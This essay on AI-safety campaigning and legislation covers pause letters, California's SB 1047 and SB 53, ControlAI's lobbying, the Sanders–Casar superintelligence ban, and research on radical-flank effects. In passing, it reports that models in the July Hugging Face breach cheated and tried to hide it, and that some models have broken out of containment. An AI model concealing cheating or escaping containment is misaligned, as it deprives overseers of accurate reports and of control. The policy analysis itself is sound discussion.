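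Tegmark thought the letter had succeeded in another way, by making it acceptable to voice fears that people had kept quiet to avoid sounding like Luddites. Some later events fit this view. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries meeting in Britain agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But the letter appeared less than four months after ChatGPT was released, and many of these people might have spoken up without the letter.

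The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In one respect this was a larger demand than the 2023 letter's six-month pause, because the ban might never end. It was also easier to sign, since it would forbid something no company had yet built, while the 2023 letter would have stopped work already under way. No company or government accepted the demand, but within a year two members of Congress had put a similar one into a bill.

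### California's two bills

The campaign that eventually changed the law had asked for much less than a halt. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

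Exactly a year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Some of the requirements Newsom vetoed have come back. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would revive the shutdown requirement, with the same $100 million threshold. Fortune reports that in September Newsom himself signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies.

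LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites recent assessments that the state laws may be ill-equipped for an event like the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI did report that breach to the European Union's AI regulators.

### Had lawmakers simply never heard the case?

The campaign group ControlAI sends lawmakers cold emails, briefs them in person about extinction and superintelligence, and asks them to publicly back binding regulation. By February 2026, after little more than a year of this work in the UK, it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign. It also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

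Alfour (2026), who devised the plan, uses these numbers in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* to dispute experts' warnings that such talk was too far outside the Overton window, the range of views that politicians consider respectable. He thinks most lawmakers had never heard the case, and that persuading them was the easiest step once someone explained it. He wants policy groups to stop worrying about respectability until they have informed every politician.

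Some politicians have been willing to hear about extinction, since 112 of them signed a statement about it. They signed months before the Hugging Face breach, so that incident cannot explain their support.

At least some politicians had already heard the case. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that a bipartisan Senate plan for AI already had a section on safeguarding against its risks in May 2024. But a politician can hear the warning without taking it in. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

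The signatures are weaker evidence of commitment. One commenter on Alfour's post counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. Of the five MPs the commenter looked up, only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence, and even he did not seem to treat it as a priority. Another motion about AI had recently drawn 33 MPs, which suggests that a few dozen will sign most things critical of AI. The head of a French group that does similar work was more impressed by the signatures.

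Another reader asked how many lawmakers ControlAI had approached. Three in four of those it briefed gave their support, but lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. If ControlAI had to approach 1,000 lawmakers to get its 150 meetings, 11% of those approached gave their support.

Legislation may also stall for reasons other than lawmakers' ignorance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against opening with extinction, and notes that Britain's AI bill has stalled although 89% of the public want an independent regulator with real powers. Sanders blames money, saying the AI industry has spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. If he is right, a lawmaker can understand the danger and still vote with the industry. Alfour accepts that action is now one of the hard parts, since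 most representatives can do little alone and each needs to be given a specific task.

So the experts who thought politicians would refuse to listen were too cautious, but those who doubted that blunt talk would produce laws sooner than patient work on testing and standards have not yet been proved wrong. (On whether blunt demands hinder that work, see *Can demanding too much set back smaller gains?*) Alfour also argues that, whatever the results, people who believe AI may cause extinction are dishonest if they hide this from the officials they advise.

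### Small marches and large audiences

The street protests of 2026 were small compared with the nuclear freeze rally of 1982, which drew several thousand times as many people. On 28 February a couple of hundred people marched through King's Cross in London, where OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have offices, in what MIT Technology Review called one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever. About 110 people had signed up beforehand for a march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 11 July. The marchers wanted each company's chief executive to promise publicly to pause if the others did.

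Campaigners have found larger audiences online. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* asks people to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels this autumn. The campaign's backers include video creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total. The number of signatures will be a better measure of support, because the subscriber total counts many people more than once and subscribers have not necessarily signed.

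### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Axios described Sanders as the first prominent US politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would ban human-level systems too. It also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes undermining the US government.

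The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would review companies' plans before they developed advanced models, approve the models before release, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's Senate office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

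Several employees of the companies the bill would restrict have endorsed it as individuals. Besides Scholz at Google DeepMind, they include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that had signed that month's letter to the Senate, did not endorse the bill. It praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

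The bill has not moved, and neither have most of the milder AI bills. In mid-September, senators said that none of the AI bills before them was moving, Stanciuc reports. These included a safety bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, who were pressing their leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Because bills that ask for far less have also stalled, the ban's failure is little help in judging how much its ambition hurt its chances. All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

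### Objections to the ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the US needed an AI agency. He can see a case for a pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it would guarantee that the US fell behind. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but the ban would not depend on one.

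Marcus prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let companies build more capable and autonomous systems only after they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. The two rules differ mainly in how the restriction ends. Congress would have to pass a new law to lift Sanders's ban, whereas under Aguirre's wording a company could earn permission by proving its system safe, which gives it a reason to invest in safety research. If nobody ever finds such a proof, the two rules have much the same effect.

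The libertarian magazine Reason criticizes how the bill is drafted. One of the six traits it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers, another listed trait. By their account, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already run. Its criminal penalties also apply to people who break the law recklessly, not just intentionally.

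Some supporters of a halt might welcome a ban on today's most advanced systems. But Casar has told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and its text doesn't make clear which current models would still be allowed. The sponsors could fix this by adding a measurable threshold. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) also objects that a ban would sacrifice both medical advances and lower costs, which better drafting would not resolve.

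Casar has already begun to ask for less. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. A few days later he proposed a "skinny bill" on RSI alone for the new Congress, which he thought might even attract Republicans.

### What legislators and governments prefer

By December 2026, three milder bills had replaced the ban as the main proposals in Congress. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills, and the table lists the ban alongside them.

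| Bill | Who checks advanced models | Limits on development itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet department, which must approve release | Bans superintelligence; pauses other advanced work until rules exist |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Regulators may cap how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations; release needs approval | No cap on pace |
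| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations; no binding federal safety standards | No cap on pace |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what campaigners for a halt want. It would let a federal regulator require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research, as Casar's skinny bill also aims to do. It is the only one of the four bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. The government could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other powers would not start for 18 months.

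Other governments and the UN Secretary-General are also asking for control of AI rather than a halt to its development. On 30 November, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, his office announced. He wants international principles before a British AI law. A week earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

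Executive action in Washington has gone further than legislation. The administration already reviews some models before release, and Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These measures apply to companies now, but none of them stops development, and a president can drop them more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

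### What changed the discussion?

In 2023, many experts thought a six-month pause was naive. Three years later, a senator was proposing a permanent ban, and the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Campaigning, company warnings, accidents and progress in AI could each explain the change.

The best evidence that campaigning works comes from Britain, where lawmakers signed before the summer's accidents. A US Senate bill from March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also predates the accidents. But many people oppose data centres because of electricity costs and pollution, so the bill is not clear evidence of worry about superintelligence.

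Sanders relies heavily on the companies' warnings. He argued that if their leaders admit they are losing control, letting them continue is irresponsible. His bill to ban superintelligence appeared in the same week as an appeal to the UN from technology executives (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Three of the same companies' heads had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but Congress passed nothing, and Alfour complains that the signatories then became less explicit.

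The groups that wrote to the Senate through Americans for Responsible Innovation in September said the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts demanded a strong response. Sanders's announcement cited the Hugging Face breach, in which the models had also tried to hide their cheating. Of the three creators whose reasons Team Human quotes, one cites the breach and the other two mention the environment, critical thinking and misinformation, so a growing list of names may include people with quite different worries.

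Visible progress in AI best explains the policies that took effect. The June export controls on an Anthropic model came before the breach and were a reaction to what the model could do. Campaigners are unlikely to have persuaded President Trump to impose them, given his hostility to limits on AI. Progress may have influenced Casar too. He posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

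### Evidence that could separate the causes

In the US, these causes came too close together to separate their effects by date alone. Anthropic's warning and the export controls came in June, the breach in July, and the executives' appeals and the ban bill in September.

Comparing countries would help show how much the campaign has achieved, because every legislature learned of the same breach and new models but ControlAI has briefed only some of them. Suppose the share of British MPs who mention superintelligence in debate rose from 2% to 12% over two years, while in a similar country without such a campaign it rose from 2% to 9%. That would suggest the campaign caused about three of the ten percentage points. The comparison would be misleading if ControlAI had chosen Britain because its politicians were already receptive.

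An experiment would avoid that problem. ControlAI could list lawmakers, approach a randomly chosen half first, and count speeches, questions and votes in both halves six months later. It would have to include everyone it approached, even those who ignored the email, which would also supply the missing total of lawmakers approached. Signatures on ControlAI's own statement should not count, because only the first half would have been asked to sign.

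Drafting papers could show where the text of a bill came from. If Sanders's staff worked from an advocacy group's definitions, or the SAFE AI Act's limits on pace came from a company's proposal, that would be better evidence of influence than the order of events. Interviews with staff would be weaker evidence, since few people like to admit that lobbyists or frightening headlines persuaded them.

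The causes may also have much more effect together than separately. Suppose a briefing alone leads 2% of lawmakers to act, an accident alone 3%, and both together 15%. Nobody could then say how much of the 15% each caused, but campaigners would know that briefings before an accident were worthwhile. Researchers could test this roughly in Britain, where ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers by February, before the breach in July. They could check whether those lawmakers did more about AI in the months after the breach than colleagues with similar records who had not been briefed.

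## Can demanding too much set back smaller gains?

People who want audits or licensing of advanced AI sometimes see campaigners for a halt as a danger to their own work. They have four separate worries:

- The campaigners may take money, staff and legislators' attention from measures that could pass.
- They may cost other safety advocates their credibility, if officials come to think the whole field unreasonable.
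- They may provoke opponents who would have ignored a milder proposal.
- They may win only part of what they ask for, and that part may do more harm than good.

### Do bold campaigns drain money from modest ones?

The earlier comparison of a halt with a licensing law assumed a single group with a fixed budget, but a movement's total budget can grow. Suppose a campaign for a halt raises $1 million, of which $300,000 would otherwise have gone to groups working on licensing. If the campaign's publicity also prompts donors who prefer a milder measure to give those groups $400,000, the groups end up with $100,000 more than they would have had without the campaign.

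The sociologist Herbert Haines studied donations to seven major US civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). He coined the term "radical flank effect" for a change that a movement's extreme groups cause in support for its moderate ones. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, reports that Haines found no white backlash against radical black organisations, and that white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. But Haines could not observe what donors would have given without the radicals, and they may have given more because civil rights was constantly in the news.

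Legislators' time is harder to increase than donations. The proposed ban on superintelligence has taken up little of that time so far, since neither it nor the milder AI bills have reached a floor vote.

### What extreme protest does to support

Most experiments on whether activists go too far concern their tactics rather than their demands. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on protests for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. When protesters used extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, participants supported the movement less in all six experiments and its cause less in five. They thought the tactics immoral and identified less with the people who used them. According to the psychology site Psyciencia, 3,399 people took part, and extreme tactics put off supporters of a cause as well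 as neutral observers. The dilemma is that such tactics can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

Later researchers agree that extreme tactics hurt the activists who use them, but disagree about whether they hurt the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested the reactions of 8,001 French citizens to four climate protests, from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists and policies such as a carbon tax. Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not support the activists' goals significantly less. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a similar result from two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Studies of that size could easily miss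 a small loss of support that the French study could detect, so extreme tactics probably do reduce support for the cause a little.

These findings matter most to activists who block roads or damage buildings. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, so it could avoid these harms, but its demands could still hurt its cause.

### Extreme demands without extreme tactics

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested demands and tactics separately. In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about two invented animal rights groups. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the use of animal products, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with animal blood. The second was the same moderate group in every version. Participants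 rated their support for each group on a seven-point scale.

| The first group's approach | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand | 4.46 | 5.11 |
| Extreme demand | 2.53 | 5.15 |
| Peaceful tactics | 3.94 | 5.01 |
| Extreme tactics | 2.99 | 5.25 |

An extreme demand lowered support for the first group by almost two points, about twice as much as extreme tactics did. But it made no real difference to the moderate group, whereas extreme tactics helped that group slightly by making it look less radical. A second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, showed the same pattern. When the first group threw stones at the cars of oil company staff, support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale. When the first group demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year instead of a gradual phase-out over 15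 years, support for the moderate group did not change significantly.

If this holds for AI, a group that calls for a halt mostly hurts itself and does little harm to groups that want licensing. This also undermines the common defence that bold demands make modest ones look reasonable.

There are reasons for caution about both conclusions. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to notice, and no opponent told them that the groups were really the same. The extreme demands would also have taken away participants' meat or cars. A ban on superintelligence would take away nothing that people use now, and over half of US voters already oppose building it. Campaigners for a ban may therefore lose less support than the invented groups did.

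The benefit from extreme tactics is also unreliable. The French researchers found no such benefit for a moderate climate group. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The moderates gained support in the British experiment, but the main effect in the American one was that the radicals lost support.

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on the effects of ambitious demands may be a 2019 study by Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, which Dasch and colleagues cite. They analysed the US climate debate during the campaign to make universities sell their fossil-fuel investments. Few universities agreed, but milder ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. Campaigners for a halt hope for the same effect. However, this is a single case, and the attention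 did not lead to a carbon tax.

### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the pollster YouGov survey a national sample before and after. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth.

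Social Change Lab takes this as evidence of a positive radical flank effect. However, a UN climate conference began in the same week and was probably why support for climate policies rose. The researchers reply that the conference alone can't explain the pattern, because greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with more support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies. But some people may have followed environmental news more closely that fortnight and learned more about both groups. The survey cannot rule this out because it had no comparison group that never heard of the protests.

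For people who want new laws, the finding about policies matters more, because a protest can bring a moderate group new members without increasing support for its legislation. Support for the policies did not grow with awareness of the protesters, and there were weak signs that people who were already unsympathetic turned further against the policies.

### What the 323 campaigns can't show

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) compares 628 nonviolent and violent campaigns between 1900 and 2019, up from 323 in Chenoweth's earlier work with Maria Stephan. Of the campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. Since 2010, the rates have fallen to under 34% for nonviolent campaigns and 8% for violent ones.

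Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements for the decline. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7% of a country's population at its peak, but since 2010 the figure has been 1.3%. Movements have also relied too much on demonstrations and neglected strikes and other forms of non-cooperation. Even 1.3% of Americans would be more than four million people, while this year's marches against AI companies drew a few hundred at most.

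Every campaign in the data sought to bring down a government or win independence. With no smaller demands for comparison, the data cannot show whether a campaign for a halt does worse than one for audits. Some of these campaigns did win their enormous demands, usually with far more support than AI campaigners have.

### Would milder demands have met less opposition?

The worry about provoking opponents has some historical basis. Skocpol thought the failed climate bill of 2009 left campaigners with fiercer opponents. Landau-Taylor predicts a government race, which would be worse than opposition.

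But the AI industry also fights modest rules. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funding committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who do not share its pro-AI agenda. States were debating transparency laws at the time, and Sanders and Casar did not propose their ban until a year later. Campaigners had been calling for a pause since 2023, so they may have contributed to the industry's opposition. But companies already had reason to resist audits and liability, and would probably have done so even if campaigners had dropped the demand for a halt.

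Opposition would do more damage if it turned AI safety into a partisan cause. PauseAI's US branch tries hard to avoid this because its organisers saw it happen to climate change. Democrats are already more likely than Republicans to consider the risks very serious, and the ban's two leading sponsors are both on the left. The SAFE AI Act, which came later and is less demanding, has a Republican sponsor, so the ban has not yet turned every Republican against AI safety measures.

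### Winning the wrong half

A campaign for a worldwide pause might win only a national one. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that campaigners should judge their demand by the pause that governments would probably adopt. She expected it to leave out some countries and to cover software but not the development of faster chips, and predicted three kinds of harm:

- Safety researchers would have to work with weaker models. Belrose believes that they learn by testing ideas on real systems, and that the theory they wrote before capable models existed achieved little.
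- Chips would keep improving. If their performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could suddenly train far more powerful models, with less time to notice and correct faults.
- Development would move to countries with looser rules, or to illegal laboratories.

Her first argument was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. They now have much more capable models to study, including some that have broken out of containment. A long pause would still keep them from seeing the next generation's faults, though.

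Her second point depends on how long the pause lasts and how it ends. At the rate she assumes, chips improve only about 1.7-fold in two years, and a government could lift the limits in stages. She also assumes that progress would be gradual without a pause, which seems less likely now that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

Her third argument has become more persuasive, because the best Chinese models are only months behind. Marcus opposes the Sanders–Casar ban for a similar reason. Campaigners who accept the point could, for instance, ask for a domestic halt that takes full effect only when other leading countries join. This would reduce the risk of winning a harmful policy, but also the chance of winning anything soon.

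Belrose would oppose a worldwide halt even if countries were more likely to agree to one, because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny too likely.

### The case for a condition

A conditional pause is meant to avoid some of these problems. In one version from the same 2023 debate, companies would have to stop when a model could reliably do most of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help. They could resume only after showing that they had dealt with the danger. Supporters argue that researchers could study stronger models before the pause, and that the pause might last longer because the evidence of danger would be clearer. It would also be easier to pass, because most people can agree not to build something that tests have shown to be very dangerous, and no company would have to give up what it is already doing.

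A conditional pause depends on tests, which is its weak point. Companies have a reason to design or run the tests so that their models stay just below the threshold, and a model might become dangerous in a way that nobody tested for. A conditional pause is also harder to explain in a slogan. One supporter of the idea guessed that a public campaign gets about five words to make its case, and therefore expected a popular movement to end up demanding an unconditional pause. The supporter also feared that companies under public pressure would choose safety work that looked good over work that was useful.

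The Hugging Face breach in July was close to the kind of warning sign that proposals for a conditional pause describe, so the difference between a conditional pause and an immediate one is now less clear. Anyone who still prefers a conditional pause should be able to say whether the breach met the condition and, if not, what would. Otherwise, the pause can be put off indefinitely.

### Should there be a popular movement at all?

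In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the field has two assets, the credibility of its experts and a public that already favours regulation, and that a movement would put both at risk. Officials who see crude slogans and strange alliances would think less of the researchers who share the label "AI safety". They may also dismiss real public concern as something wealthy donors paid for. His example is the Senate's rejection in 2025 of a ban on state AI laws. In his view, opposition to the ban persuaded 99 senators because it looked spontaneous, and would have been weaker if there had been evidence that safety groups organised it.

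Leicht also expects a movement to drift from its original aims. Useful policies change as the technology does, and a movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, for example, would now be demanding something unworkable. Climate campaigners can point to temperatures and road safety campaigners can count deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction falling, so organisers would struggle to explain why they had changed their demands. People who joined because of jobs, children's safety or dislike of technology companies would then take over, and the movement would stop campaigning about extinction. Leicht would prefer narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as artists who care about copyright. He later clarified that he values democratic engagement but objects to building it strategically.

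Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers him in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. McCoy argues that Congress will eventually pass AI legislation and that organised constituencies will shape it. If the safety movement stays out of ordinary politics, "its concerns will be left out". He says persuasion won't let researchers match the industry's money, so they need allies who already have reasons to fight, such as workers who fear for their jobs. The article cites a 2025 poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. This supports both men, because extinction may need a coalition to get onto the agenda, but a coalition would have good reason to neglect it.

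Leicht's argument about credibility is plausible, but the events of 2026 count against its strongest version. Reporters did question peaceful groups after the attack on Sam Altman's home, as he would have predicted. Yet by December Congress had more serious AI bills before it than ever. Alarming incidents may explain that progress, and it might have been faster without the marches, but officials did not stop listening to experts. Leicht's warning about capture has more support, because Team Human's backers have mixed motives. Casar, though, has narrowed his demand to the automation of AI research, which is what many safety researchers worry about.

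MIRI rejects the advice to sound moderate, and its staff give three reasons for "simply telling the truth as we know it" instead. Many other groups already take the pragmatic approach, so candid voices are scarce. Audiences are tired of political manipulation and can recognise it. And the measures MIRI wants are so drastic that officials will adopt them only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, including their own children's.

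Only the last two are predictions about what works, and MIRI admits that it is hard to measure how effective its communications are. The 112 British politicians who signed ControlAI's statement show that some will accept a blunt message, but it has not yet led them to pass a law. The appeal to honesty does not depend on results. It gives people who expect extinction a good reason to tell officials so, but no reason to oppose an audit law that they think would help a little. They can truthfully say that the law is worth passing and that it is not enough.

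### Different groups, different demands

If MIRI demands a halt while other groups negotiate over audits, the movement might get the benefits of both. Social Change Lab's Cathy Rogers gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked it, and the group said its direct action had failed to achieve its goals, but moderate organisations working on insulation gained traction and the government changed some policies. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, from the University of Hamburg, suggests that this combination works best when radical and moderate groups highlight similar grievances, because the radicals attract attention that the moderates can use.

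Moderates benefit from a more radical group only when people can tell the two apart. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the groups are closely linked. Suppose that support for a licensing group rises by 4 points among people who distinguish it from a radical group, and falls by 6 among those who don't. The licensing group gains only if more than 60% of its audience can tell the difference. If the radicals differ only in what they demand, the gain may be close to zero, as it was in the experiments. Any confusion would then lower overall support for the licensing group, unless the radicals' publicity makes up for it.

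Leicht doubts that AI safety groups can look distinct to outsiders. Few people outside the field know its factions, and many of its organisations share donors, which opponents in Washington already watch closely. Staff also move between organisations. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, who had campaigned on extinction risk, to run its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

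MIRI has weakened the arrangement by writing that many people at the pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but say something milder in public. A congressional staffer who reads this could reasonably suspect that a request for audits is the first step towards a shutdown. Moderate groups can answer that suspicion only by stating what they think of a halt, including when they would support one. The Alliance for Secure AI did part of this when it declined to endorse the ban. Groups whose staff disagree about a halt could say so and explain why audits would be worth having either way.
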